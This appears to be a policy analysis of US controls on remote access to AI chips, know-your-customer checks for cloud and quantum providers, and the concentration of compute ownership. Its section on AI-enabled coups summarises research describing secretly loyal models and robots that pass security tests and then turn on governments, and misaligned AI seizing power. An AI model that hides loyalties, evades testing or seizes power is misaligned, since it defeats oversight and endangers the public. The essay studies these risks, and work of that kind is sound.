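American rules have long treated an export as the movement of something, such as shipped hardware, transmitted code, or software that people abroad can download. A customer in Beijing can run a job on a server in Virginia without the server moving. BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud is not subject to its export rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

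Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) traces the reasoning through three advisory opinions. In 2009 BIS decided that when a customer uses rented machines to create controlled technology and then sends it abroad, the customer, not the provider, is the exporter. In 2011 it concluded that a provider therefore needs no deemed-export licence for a foreign engineer who can access customers' controlled data on its network. In 2014 it found that no software is exported when people use a program on the provider's server without downloading it.

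These opinions made sense for the cloud services of the time, because a provider with a million customers could not examine each one's work, and an hour on an ordinary server had little military value. Latham & Watkins credit the 2014 opinion with letting online software grow quickly, because companies did not have to treat every customer interaction as a possible export.

The same reading caused trouble after October 2022, when BIS began restricting AI chips by destination. BIS narrowed the gap a little in November 2023. Since then, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, even if the company takes delivery elsewhere. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore could not import the GPUs without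 a licence, but it could still rent them from a Malaysian firm.

BIS restated the 2023 requirement on 31 May 2026. Holland & Knight (2026) point out that under the same guidance, "bona fide operators" of data centres could keep using chips they already had "until further notice", but that BIS did not define the term. Operators with Chinese clients could reasonably have read this as permission to carry on.

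### The rule of November 2026

The further notice came less than six months later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, so it binds companies while the public can still comment on it, until 19 January 2027. Unusually, BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

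Following Executive Order 14434, the rule uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, wherever earlier rules used "artificial intelligence". An "advanced SI semiconductor" is an AI chip such as the Rubin GPU, and nothing in the rule depends on a machine being more intelligent than people.

The rule puts a condition on the chips rather than declaring that renting out a computer is an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced AI chip needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that gives "significant" computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5. That group is the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which has more than 20 members, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS will decide applications case by case. "Knowledge" in export law includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller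 can't avoid the requirement by not asking.

The new restrictions depend on the client's nationality, wherever the data centre is, so a data centre in Norway or Japan now comes under them if it takes on a large enough Chinese client. Johnson describes the restrictions as applying to data centres inside embargoed countries, but exporters already needed a licence to ship advanced chips there.

Morrison Foerster describe several features that make the condition hard to avoid:

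- **Linked data centres.** Computing power counts as significant above 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, at one site or across several that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator cannot split a cluster between two buildings, connect them, and count each separately.
- **Changes of use.** Suppose a Thai operator imports chips for a local bank and later wants to rent them to a company in Hangzhou. If the new service exceeds the threshold, the operator needs a licence, although no chip has moved. US rules treat a change of end use within a foreign country as a kind of transfer.
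- **No minimum American content.** A foreign-made product can normally escape US rules if only a small share of its value comes from controlled American parts. For this control, a covered American chip stays covered even inside a foreign-made server.

Data centres that served such clients before publication have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", so BIS is threatening their next order of chips. That should be effective against an operator that wants to grow, since it will need new hardware within a year or two, but less so against one that already has all the chips it needs. Morrison Foerster also says the rule makes contestable claims about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal.

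Commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos to show a customer, are exempt because BIS says they do not pose the same threat. The exemption spares online shops and social media companies, but data centre operators have to know whether a client is running a recommender or a language model, since large Chinese internet companies run both on the same kinds of chip. How much an operator can technically observe is a separate question.

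The rule also requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's clients are. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. The requirement does not apply to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States if the exporter files reports, which Stan says are monthly. An American cloud company can therefore equip a site in Malaysia without the licence that its Malaysian competitor needs, which adds to the American company's market power. BIS also lists possible penalties for governments that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions and a lower standing in the export control system.

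The rule still leaves a large gap for chips in American data centres. It covers chips that leave the United States or move between or within foreign countries, and it describes its target as overseas data centres. A sale from NVIDIA to a data centre in Virginia is not an export, so the new licence requirement does not appear to apply if that data centre then rents the chips to a Chinese company. Wiley's lawyers think the rule materially narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing but does not entirely overturn it.

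### What 12,000,000 aggregate TPP amounts to

To convert the threshold into chips, divide it by the TPP of one chip, here the Rubin GPU and the older H200:

- 12,000,000 / 140,000 = 85.7, so 86 Rubin GPUs exceed the threshold
- 12,000,000 / 15,800 = 759.5, so 760 H200s exceed it

A full rack of 72 Rubin GPUs stays below the threshold, so an operator can rent one rack to Chinese clients without a licence but needs a licence to rent them two at the same site.

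The training capacity of such a cluster follows from the definition of TPP. Dividing by the bit length gives the speed. At 8 bits, 12,000,000 / 8 is 1.5 million trillion operations a second, or 1.5 × 10^18. At the 40% of peak assumed earlier, over the 7,776,000 seconds in 90 days, the cluster performs:

1.5 × 10^18 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 4.7 × 10^24 operations

That is about one twenty-first of 10^26, the figure in both the abandoned American rule on model weights and the Chinese draft. A cluster at the threshold would need more than five years to perform 10^26 operations. To do so in 90 days, a developer would need about 1,840 Rubin GPUs, with a total TPP of roughly 257 million. Using 4-bit arithmetic would double the threshold cluster's output and 16-bit arithmetic would at least halve it, but in either case the cluster would still fall far short of 10^26 operations in 90 days.

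A cluster at the threshold is still powerful enough to matter. DeepSeek's V3 model, which drew worldwide attention to Chinese AI at the end of 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or piece of one), and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, the training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which a cluster at the threshold could match in about nine weeks. BIS also wants to limit the running of advanced models. At four GPUs per copy, 86 Rubins could run 21 copies of a trillion-parameter model at once, enough for a busy commercial service or a large team of automated hackers.

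The rule begins to apply well below the largest training runs, which gives BIS a margin. The threshold is harder to evade for a large training run than for work that divides easily, such as answering users' questions, running small experiments or generating training data for a new model. A Chinese developer could rent one rack from each of 26 unconnected data centres without exceeding the threshold at any of them, and together the racks would have the raw capacity for a 10^26 run in a quarter. But slow links would leave them idle for most of a joint training run. If the operators connected them well enough to work as one machine, the racks would probably count as linked.

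As chips get faster, it also takes fewer of them to reach a fixed threshold. If the next rack is at least a fifth faster than today's, a single rack will exceed it, and almost any serious rental to a Chinese company will need a licence. BIS may want that, but it would be stricter than the policy it has just announced.

BIS says the rule further aligns remote access with the controls on physical shipment, but the alignment is only rough. A Rubin GPU is far too powerful to qualify for case-by-case review under the January 2026 policy on sales to China, so BIS would normally refuse to license its sale there. However, BIS will consider large rentals of Rubin GPUs to Chinese companies case by case. On paper, a Chinese company is more likely to get permission to rent the best chips abroad than to buy them, an outcome that Egan and Heim's argument about revocable access supports.

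### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been working on a more direct approach, the Remote Access Security Act. It would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind BIS's powers, to let BIS regulate and license remote access as it does exports, re-exports and transfers. Using a chip over a network could then require a licence even if the chip never left the United States.

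The House passed an earlier version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler reintroduced the bill in April 2025, and two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a companion bill in December. A House committee approved Lawler's bill by 51 to 0, and the full House passed it by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026. Latham & Watkins reported in March 2026 that the bill was waiting in the Senate Banking Committee, and in mid-November ABC News still described it only as having passed the House. If the Senate does not act before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill.

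The House text defines remote access as a foreign person's access to an item under US export jurisdiction from a different physical location, through a network connection such as the internet or a cloud service. The definition also requires that the access be purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent, and that the Commerce Secretary determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to US national security or foreign policy.

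Including negligence sets a demanding standard for cloud providers, though the bill doesn't change the state of mind required for criminal liability. The definition doesn't list countries. Representative Michael Baumgartner told the House that it covers people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, but "foreign person" would equally include a researcher in Toronto. In practice, the Secretary's determination would narrow the definition. The bill would give BIS the authority to require licences, but it would restrict no one until BIS wrote rules on which items, users and uses need them.

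The November rule makes the bill less urgent, but not redundant. Senator Dave McCormick, who sponsors the Senate version, argued that BIS had no authority to require a licence when bad actors train models on American chips remotely. If he is right, that explains why the rule attaches its condition to shipments of chips and why data centres inside the United States seem to fall outside it. The bill would fill that gap and make the policy easier to defend if a data centre challenged the rule in court.

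The November rule also doesn't cover quantum computers. It applies to AI chips and the computers that contain them, under entries 3A090 and 4A090 of the control list, while quantum computers have their own entry, 4A906. A company needs a licence to ship a controlled quantum computer to China. But if it keeps the machine in Colorado and sells time on it to a Chinese laboratory, BIS's 2009 opinion still seems to be the starting point, and the company generally needs no export licence.

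The House bill's wording would reach such a machine. With a few exclusions, US export jurisdiction covers every item in the United States and every item of American origin anywhere, whether or not it is on the control list. Even a pencil made in Ohio is covered, although almost nobody needs a licence to ship one. Quantinuum's Helios therefore qualifies even though its published error rate puts it outside the 2024 table, and so does an IBM machine in Germany. A processor in Munich from the Finnish maker IQM would qualify only if it contained enough controlled American parts or derived from American technology in one of the ways the rules specify. A chemist in Shanghai who logs in to Helios is a foreign person using a network from another place, so the only condition left to meet would be the Secretary's determination.

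A 2024 version of the bill in the U.S. Congress expressly listed access to quantum computers that might help with cyberattacks or otherwise threaten national security. The 2026 House text dropped the examples but kept a general definition, so it does not exclude quantum computers. The Senate version still has a list, which covers training AI models for weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and abusive surveillance. If the Senate's wording prevailed and a court read that list as complete, it would probably not cover quantum processors.

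### Know-your-customer checks

All of these controls require the provider to know who its client is. Know-your-customer rules, which are familiar from banking, require a company to establish a client's identity and ownership, and sometimes the purpose of the business. The Commerce Department published the most detailed American proposal for cloud providers in January 2024. It was based on a 2021 executive order on foreign hackers who rented American servers, and a 2023 order on AI added a duty to report large training runs.

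The 2024 draft would have required American providers of rented computing infrastructure, and their foreign resellers, to find out whether each customer was foreign. If a trading company in Dubai wanted 2,000 GPUs for three months, the provider would have to collect the company's name, address, payment details, telephone number and email address. It would also have to identify the company's ultimate owners and verify who they were. It would log the IP addresses the client connected from and keep the file for two years after the account closed. If the client might be training a large model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity, the provider would report that to Commerce. The provider would certify each year that its checks were in order, and Commerce could order it to restrict accounts from particular countries or people.

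The draft seems never to have become a final rule. President Trump revoked the 2023 AI order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the duty to report training runs. In June 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a milder measure, the Cloud Security Act. According to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), the bill would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce. Providers might want such a law because American privacy law limits what they can tell the government about their customers without a legal order.

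The November rule brings in part of the 2024 scheme through a different mechanism. BIS expects data centres, foundries and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for direct and indirect ownership by people in the embargoed countries. The rule is narrower than the 2024 draft, since providers must establish where a client's ultimate parent has its headquarters but have no general duty to report training runs.

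*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes know-your-customer checks for a different purpose, as part of a "Compute Pause Button" that could stop anyone, anywhere, from training a dangerously powerful model. The checks would be combined with a chip registry and records of each transfer, so that inspectors could see when someone was assembling too much compute. A laboratory in San Francisco would face the same checks as one in Beijing. This is the more logical design if the danger comes from the model rather than its owner's nationality, but American and Chinese developers would both have to accept it.

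The privacy objection is strongest against the 2024 draft. To find its foreign customers, a provider has to check every customer, including people who rent a small server for a website or a political newspaper. It would then hold identity documents, payment details and login records. Hackers and governments would want these files, including governments that some customers have good reason to fear. Foreign customers might also prefer a local provider to one that reports to the US government.

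Supporters can reply that a size threshold removes most of this problem. Egan and Heim proposed limiting the duty to clients with enough compute for high-risk frontier development. Even the much lower November threshold is far above what a private person rents. At an assumed two to three dollars per GPU-hour, renting 760 H200s for 90 days costs between three and five million dollars. A client of that size negotiates a contract, and the provider already needs to know who will pay. Such clients are few and nearly all companies, so the check reveals little about anyone's private life.

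This reply works for large-scale training, but it gives up much of the original purpose. The hackers who prompted the 2021 order rented ordinary servers, and a criminal today can do damage with a handful of GPUs and an open model. A threshold that exempts small customers would exempt these criminals too. Governments may have to choose between a narrow check aimed at rival AI developers and a broad one aimed at crime, and the case for the narrow check is much stronger.

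A large cloud company can cheaply check who owns its clients because it already screens them against sanctions lists. A small data centre that rents through resellers may never meet the final user, and tracing a chain of holding companies through several countries takes lawyers. Banks have spent heavily on such checks for decades, yet money launderers still get through with shell companies and hired directors. A Chinese developer willing to spend millions on compute could try the same. Even so, the check makes evasion more expensive and leaves records that prosecutors can use later. It also gives honest providers a reason to turn down a client whose owners they can't identify.

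### The terms of quantum clouds

Quantum providers already select their users, mostly through ordinary contracts. In 2025 IBM's free plan gave account holders ten minutes of processor time a month, and its pay-as-you-go plan charged $96 a minute. Amazon Braket charged 30 cents per job plus a fee, varying by machine, for each repetition of the circuit. IBM's cloud agreement requires customers to comply with US export and sanctions law, and Amazon's requires them to warrant that they are not on any list of sanctioned or restricted parties. A small customer therefore needs little more than an account, a means of payment and a promise to meet these terms. The Jülich supercomputing centre also requires applicants to submit a research proposal, which reviewers judge on its scientific merit.

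IBM runs its own quantum computers, so it has both the customer's account and the circuit. Under Amazon's terms for Braket, the hardware manufacturer may process users' content outside Amazon's facilities, and users must authorise the transfer. A know-your-customer rule for quantum clouds would therefore have to specify whether Amazon or the manufacturer must check customers, and whether Amazon must pass on their identities.

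American terms also apply only to American services. In January 2024 the Chinese company Origin Quantum opened its Wukong machine to users worldwide, including Americans. A user IBM turns away can apply there, although Wukong, with 72 qubits and ordinary error rates, is no substitute for the best American machines.

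## The case that concentrated compute is the greater danger

Some writers worry more about the companies and governments that already have powerful machines than about outsiders who might get access to them. Supporters of export and cloud controls focus on the outsiders, such as a laboratory that imports chips, a company that rents a cluster, or someone with a login to a quantum processor. But an American owner needs no export licence to use chips in its own domestic data centre, and no cloud provider checks its identity.

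Much of the case rests on the gap in size. BIS starts requiring a licence for a Chinese client at about 760 H200s. By Epoch AI's median estimate, OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly 2,300 times as much (the H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same peak speed). So if some use of AI becomes dangerous only at great scale, OpenAI or Google could manage it long before a sanctioned client could. But size doesn't show what an owner would want to do or could get away with. That depends on how compute leads to power: an owner can exploit its customers, a state can use the companies under its jurisdiction, or a small group can replace the people whose cooperation a ruler normally needs.

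### Who owns AI compute, and who uses it

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. But owners often rent their chips to someone else. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest users, own very little of the hardware they run on. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents, are roughly:

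| Company | Owned | Used by its leading AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | no estimate |
| Amazon | 2.5 | no estimate |
| Meta | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Oracle | 1.0 | no estimate |
| OpenAI | very little | 1.7 |
| Anthropic | very little | 1.2 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The five laboratories for which estimates exist used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents between them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales by then at about 20 million, of which perhaps 16 million were running, so the five used well under half. Recommender systems, smaller developers and models for biology or robotics probably account for much of the rest.

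That share could rise quickly. In a deliberately naive illustration from Epoch AI, two developers start with a combined 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples. Their share would reach 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, they could keep quadrupling only if total spending on AI chips and data centres, already close to $1 trillion a year, more than doubled annually.

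Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and the 2023 US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Neither market here is highly concentrated by this test. The ownership figures score about 1,250 if many small owners hold the remaining 29%. The cloud market scores about 1,360 on the shares in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026), which gives Amazon 26% of a $168 billion quarterly market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. The three companies' combined share fell from 62% to 61% in a year, and Anthropic and SpaceX entered the top ten for the first time.

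Compute is much more concentrated by chip designer and by country than by cloud provider. Emberson's analysis of global capacity put NVIDIA's share of all AI compute at more than 60%, which alone adds more than 3,600 points to the concentration index. American companies own at least 71%, so a count by country gives the United States more than 5,000. A customer unhappy with Amazon can switch to Microsoft or Google, but all three are subject to the same government. The figures therefore only moderately support worries about market power in the cloud, but they support worries about NVIDIA and the American state much more strongly.

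Each measure has gaps. Epoch AI's ownership data omit some owners and stop at the end of 2025. H100-equivalents compare chips by peak 8-bit speed and ignore memory. The cloud shares measure customer spending, so they include ordinary storage and websites but leave out Meta's large fleet. NVIDIA's share understates how concentrated the supply is, because TSMC makes the chips for NVIDIA and most of its rivals.

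The figure for the United States counts compute by where its owner is headquartered, so it includes an American company's site in Malaysia. Measuring by physical location instead, Pilz and colleagues found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that about 75% of the performance of known AI supercomputers was in the United States and 15% in China. Their sample covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of world capacity and is now more than a year and a half old.

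### Market power

A developer that needs 50,000 GPUs will find few sellers with that many free. It signs with one of them for several years, and its engineers spend months tuning their code to that seller's chips and network. When the contract ends, moving would mean repeating that work and finding another 50,000 GPUs, so the seller can raise the price. The seller can also keep the newest chips for its own AI division, or sell a competing model for less than the developer has to charge.

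Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that an hour on a GPU cost about 30% more than at the start of the year, and thought demand from Anthropic and OpenAI was the most likely cause. The increase looks more like scarcity than abuse of market power. A seller with market power raises prices by holding back supply, but the big cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year.

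The evidence that compute owners favour their own products is also mixed. Anthropic rents compute from Google, Amazon and SpaceXAI, which all build competing models and so have an incentive to disadvantage it. Yet in 2026 SpaceXAI agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 site and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, roughly half of what SpaceXAI was using a few months earlier. A company determined to deny its rivals compute would not have agreed to this. Still, Anthropic may be paying well above the usual price, and SpaceXAI can decline to renew.

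Lock-in is the best-documented of the three problems, at least for ordinary cloud customers. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in July 2025 that technical and commercial barriers make it hard to leave a cloud provider, and that fewer than 1% of customers switch each year. The fees that providers charge for moving data out, which critics often blame, hardly matter to a large AI developer. Exporting a million gigabytes costs roughly $50,000 at list prices, while renting 760 H200s for 90 days costs millions. Long contracts and chip-specific code are much bigger obstacles for such a developer. Anthropic and OpenAI partly avoid the problem by renting from several providers at once, which a small company can't easily do.

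### State power

A government can use machines it doesn't own if it has jurisdiction over the companies that own them. American law, for example, lets the president require companies to put certain government orders ahead of other work, and a 2018 law lets American authorities order US providers to hand over customers' data even when the servers are abroad.

Surveillance is the most familiar worry. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989 for a population of some 16 million, and it still couldn't listen to everyone. An AI model could read everything they said. People speak around 16,000 words a day, or about 21,000 tokens. For 16 million people that makes 3.4 × 10^11 tokens. A model the size of DeepSeek's V3 does about 7.4 × 10^10 operations per token, twice its number of active parameters, so reading one day's speech takes:

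3.4 × 10^11 × 7.4 × 10^10 ≈ 2.5 × 10^22 operations

At 40% of its peak speed, a Rubin GPU performs about 6 × 10^20 operations a day, so 42 of them would keep up. Transcribing the speech might double that number, and the whole job fits on one or two racks.

This result weakens the simple version of the argument. If two racks are enough to read a medium-sized country's conversations, dividing up the world's compute would not prevent mass surveillance, because almost any government could still afford it. The hard part is collecting the conversations. Concentration matters here because a few cloud companies already hold so many emails, documents and recordings, and a government with power over those companies can demand them.

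Decryption depends much more on exclusive hardware. A state that has been recording foreign traffic gains most if it obtains a code-breaking quantum computer before its rivals do. In *Global Quantum Law* (2025), Germanò notes warnings about the geopolitical effects if one country obtains one first. That country would also have good reason to hide its success, as Britain hid its breaking of Germany's Enigma cipher for almost three decades after the Second World War. The advantage shrinks for new traffic as potential victims adopt post-quantum cryptography.

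A government can coerce countries that depend on its technology companies. When a country's banks, hospitals and ministries move their systems to foreign clouds because these are good and cheap, local alternatives decline or never start. The foreign government can then ask for something unrelated, such as a vote or a trade concession, and hint that export licences depend on the answer. Some customers have already lost cloud services after a government decision. The threat is strongest where a replacement would take longest to build, and even a country that wants its own AI data centre must usually buy the chips from American companies.

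### A small group that no longer needs helpers

*Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025) starts with how people stage coups without AI. Someone who wants to seize power needs soldiers to occupy buildings, officials to carry out decrees and technicians to keep the power running, and any of them can refuse. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, troops reached the parliament, but many were slow to act against the legislators inside, who voted within hours to end it. The Constitutional Court later said that the passive conduct of soldiers and police had helped make the vote possible.

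*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this check, even in established democracies, in three ways:

- A head of state or a general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that person.
- The leaders of an AI company could secretly train models to be loyal to them. Military robots running those models might pass every security test and turn on the government after deployment.
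- A few insiders could have sole use of AI that surpasses humans at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and use it to build up power until they could take over.

Concentrated compute matters most for the insiders with sole access, because whoever owns the chips can use them to run AI workers. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That is 880,000 agent-hours, as many hours as one mathematician would work in 440 years. Many of the agents probably duplicated each other's work, but the amount of labour is not in doubt. It is unclear how much the solution depended on human ideas. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with a colleague at Anthropic, which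 OpenAI denies having seen.

Such a workforce could run on a small share of a large company's hardware. Suppose each copy of the model occupies four Rubin GPUs and serves 20 agents at a time. Then 10,000 agents need 500 copies, or 2,000 GPUs, which equal about 18,000 H100s and would have been 1% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. Even if every agent needed its own copy, the share would be about 20%. Ten thousand human mathematicians could have resigned, refused or talked to a journalist, but with AI agents a company's leaders may need the cooperation of only the few people who can start the job and hide the logs.

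Automating AI research could widen the gap. If a laboratory's agents improve its next model, and that model improves the one after it even faster, a lead of a few months over competitors could become very large before anyone outside the laboratory knows about it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that a competitive industry could give way to exclusive control by a few people in this way.

One objection is that the plot requires extremely reliable AI. A commenter on the report's page on the discussion site LessWrong wrote that alignment would seem to be working if AI systems could take over a country and then handed power back to the person who gave the order. The commenter also thought the attempt would make it much easier for misaligned AI to seize power for itself, because plotters would have to trust their systems and couldn't easily use people to control them. A human coup is therefore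 less likely to succeed, but attempting one would be no less dangerous.

Physical force is a bigger obstacle to a company seizing power, at least for now. A data centre with a million H100-equivalents draws more than a gigawatt, and grid engineers can cut it off or police can enter it. A company's leaders would need armed people or large numbers of robots to stop them, and no AI company has either. A president already commands an army and a police force, and AI could make the president less dependent on their willingness to obey. In the near future, a head of government who gains control of AI therefore seems a greater risk than a company director who wants to become head of government.

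The argument also holds only if one group's AI is far better than everyone else's. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were too close in compute for Epoch AI to be sure which had more, and Anthropic had about two thirds of OpenAI's total. As long as the leading companies stay this close, a group that tries to use AI against a government would face opponents with similar AI. If the American government took over the leading laboratories, it would remove much of that protection at once.

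There is much less evidence that concentrated compute could lead to a coup than that it could do harm through markets and states, because nobody has tried such a coup and some of the necessary abilities don't exist yet. People who worry about a coup would answer that a successful one might be permanent, so waiting for evidence is a bad plan. That is a reasonable argument for taking the danger seriously, but people who fear a hostile state or a terrorist with a powerful model can argue the same, so it doesn't show that concentrated compute is the greater danger.

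### Standards, patents and public shareholdings in quantum computing

The quantum industry is more concentrated than the number of organisations in it suggests. MeriTalk's *Commerce Unveils $2B Quantum Push Under CHIPS Act* cites an industry count of more than 7,000 worldwide, but most of them don't build quantum computers. A partial list of those that have built gate-based machines with at least 50 qubits includes about ten organisations in four countries: IBM, Google, Quantinuum, Rigetti and Atom Computing in the United States, the University of Science and Technology of China and Origin Quantum in China, Fujitsu and the research institute RIKEN in Japan, and IQM in Finland. At the end of 2025, Quantinuum may have been the only company selling access to a machine with nearly 100 qubits and an average two-qubit error below 0.1%. These counts leave out secret machines and don't show who gets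 to use the public ones.

Germanò argues that the future of quantum computing depends more on who controls the hardware and expertise, and on the technical rules now forming around them, than on ethical guidelines. Engineers and officials must decide which designs will work together and how much error correction is enough for serious use. They usually decide this in closed or semi-closed meetings of companies, standards bodies and regulators, which rich firms can afford to send people to. If a hospital or defence ministry later insists on certified equipment, a small foreign manufacturer may be unable to sell to it, either because its working machine doesn't meet the certification requirements or because it can't afford the certifier's fees.

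Patent law could further limit who can compete. According to Germanò, quantum algorithms can resemble mathematical formulas, which the law has long treated as unpatentable, and new hardware often doesn't fit existing patent categories well. Companies may rely on broad trade secrets instead, so newcomers can't read how a device works. National security rules then reduce the number of outsiders who can examine it. Germanò concludes that these barriers could settle who takes part long before the technology matures.

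The mechanism is plausible, and its strongest point is the early timing, because a draft standard is much easier to change than one already built into a thousand machines. But Germanò doesn't name a company that a quantum standard has shut out, and relies heavily on the comparison with internet platforms. Most patents also expire 20 years after filing, so a company that filed a patent on a qubit design in 2015 will lose that protection in 2035, perhaps before the design earns much money. Trade secrets last longer, but they don't stop others from discovering the same thing independently.

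Huizing Lemstra and Propp (2026) are more cautious in *Foundations for a Lens of Quantum Governance*, finding that the governance problems of quantum technology are not necessarily unique to it and don't prove that existing frameworks have failed. But they agree with Germanò that technical guarantees can't settle who holds power over the infrastructure. With blind quantum computation, for instance, the operator can't read a client's work but can still refuse to run it.

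In 2026 the US government moved to become a part-owner of much of the quantum industry. On 21 May the Commerce Department signed letters of intent to give nine companies $2.013 billion under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip-making. According to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 9 Companies*, IBM would receive $1 billion for a new subsidiary making superconducting quantum wafers, and GlobalFoundries $375 million for a factory serving five kinds of quantum hardware. Atom Computing, D-Wave, Infleqtion, PsiQuantum, Quantinuum and Rigetti would receive up to $100 million each, and Diraq up to $38 million. In return, the department would take a minority, non-controlling stake in every company. The Next Web's *IBM lands $1bn as US backs nine quantum companies for $2bn* reports that the recipients include most of the publicly traded quantum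 companies.

The Department of Commerce signed the first five final CHIPS quantum awards on 8 September, with GlobalFoundries, Rigetti, D-Wave, PsiQuantum and Quantinuum. Together they are worth up to $775 million (Hsiao, *US finalizes US$775 million in CHIPS quantum awards, with equity attached*, 2026). Awards to Atom Computing and Diraq followed on 13 and 24 November, bringing the total to as much as $913 million (NIST, *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Atom Computing*, 2026; NIST, *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq*, 2026).

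The terms favour the government. Ivezic (2026), in *CHIPS Act Quantum Equity*, found from company filings that D-Wave, Rigetti and Quantinuum each handed over shares worth the full $100 million at signing, while about half the cash depends on milestones. A company that misses its milestones could therefore give up $100 million in shares for about $50 million in cash.

These stakes give the government little direct control. In a company worth $5 billion, $100 million buys 2%, and The Quantum Insider's *D-Wave Finalizes $100M U.S. Government Agreement for Quantum Computing R&D* confirms that the government's stake in D-Wave is non-controlling. The conflict of interest is more worrying, because the Commerce Department now profits when some manufacturers do well and also decides, through BIS, which quantum computers may be exported. IonQ and Google, which compete with those manufacturers, are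 not among the nine. The department could be tempted to license its own companies' exports too easily or to write thresholds that suit their machines. Nobody has shown that it has done either, but BIS would be easier to trust if its parent department didn't hold the shares.

### Is concentration worth having?

Defenders of large operators say that scale is efficient, and for training they are clearly right, since one site with 50,000 closely linked GPUs is far more useful than fifty sites with 1,000 each. Large clouds also waste less capacity because their customers are busy at different times. Suppose a customer needs 10 GPUs on average, with a standard deviation of 10. On its own, it would have to buy about 30 to cover nearly all of its peaks. A cloud serving 10,000 such customers needs about 102,000, or just over 10 each, if their demand varies independently.

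A company gets most of this saving long before it reaches Google's size. Ten separate clouds with 1,000 of these customers each would need about 106,000 GPUs in total, only 4% more than a single large one. Pooling therefore explains why people use clouds, but not why three companies should have 61% of the market. Chip design is a better argument for size, because designing a chip costs a lot however many a company makes. Google and Amazon can spread that cost over huge fleets, and their chips are among the few serious alternatives to NVIDIA's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026. Breaking up the biggest clouds might make cloud services more competitive but leave NVIDIA with less competition.

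In quantum computing, the usual reply is that nobody knows which hardware will win. The companies in the Commerce Department's portfolio work with superconducting circuits, trapped ions, neutral atoms, photons and electron spins in silicon. The field is hard to monopolise now because a company that dominates one of these can still lose to another. This argument is good for the present and weakens Germanò's prediction that early choices will settle everything, but it may not last. If one design reaches large-scale error correction first, money and engineers will probably move to it quickly, and its leading manufacturer could gain the position that NVIDIA has in AI. Companies with competing designs will also share GlobalFoundries as a supplier, so trouble at one factory could hold back several of them. Despite the variety of designs, about half of the $2.013 billion was for IBM.

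The last argument for concentration is that five operators can be inspected more thoroughly than five hundred. This works well against market power, since a competition authority can examine a few large companies and order them to change their terms. But supervision depends on an independent inspector, and concentration makes that independence harder to arrange. A government that relies on five companies for its own AI, its economic growth and part of its national defence will hesitate to punish any of them. When the danger is the state itself, the state would be supervising its own conduct, and having only a few operators makes it easier for the state to take control of them all.

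## The case for open access and open standards

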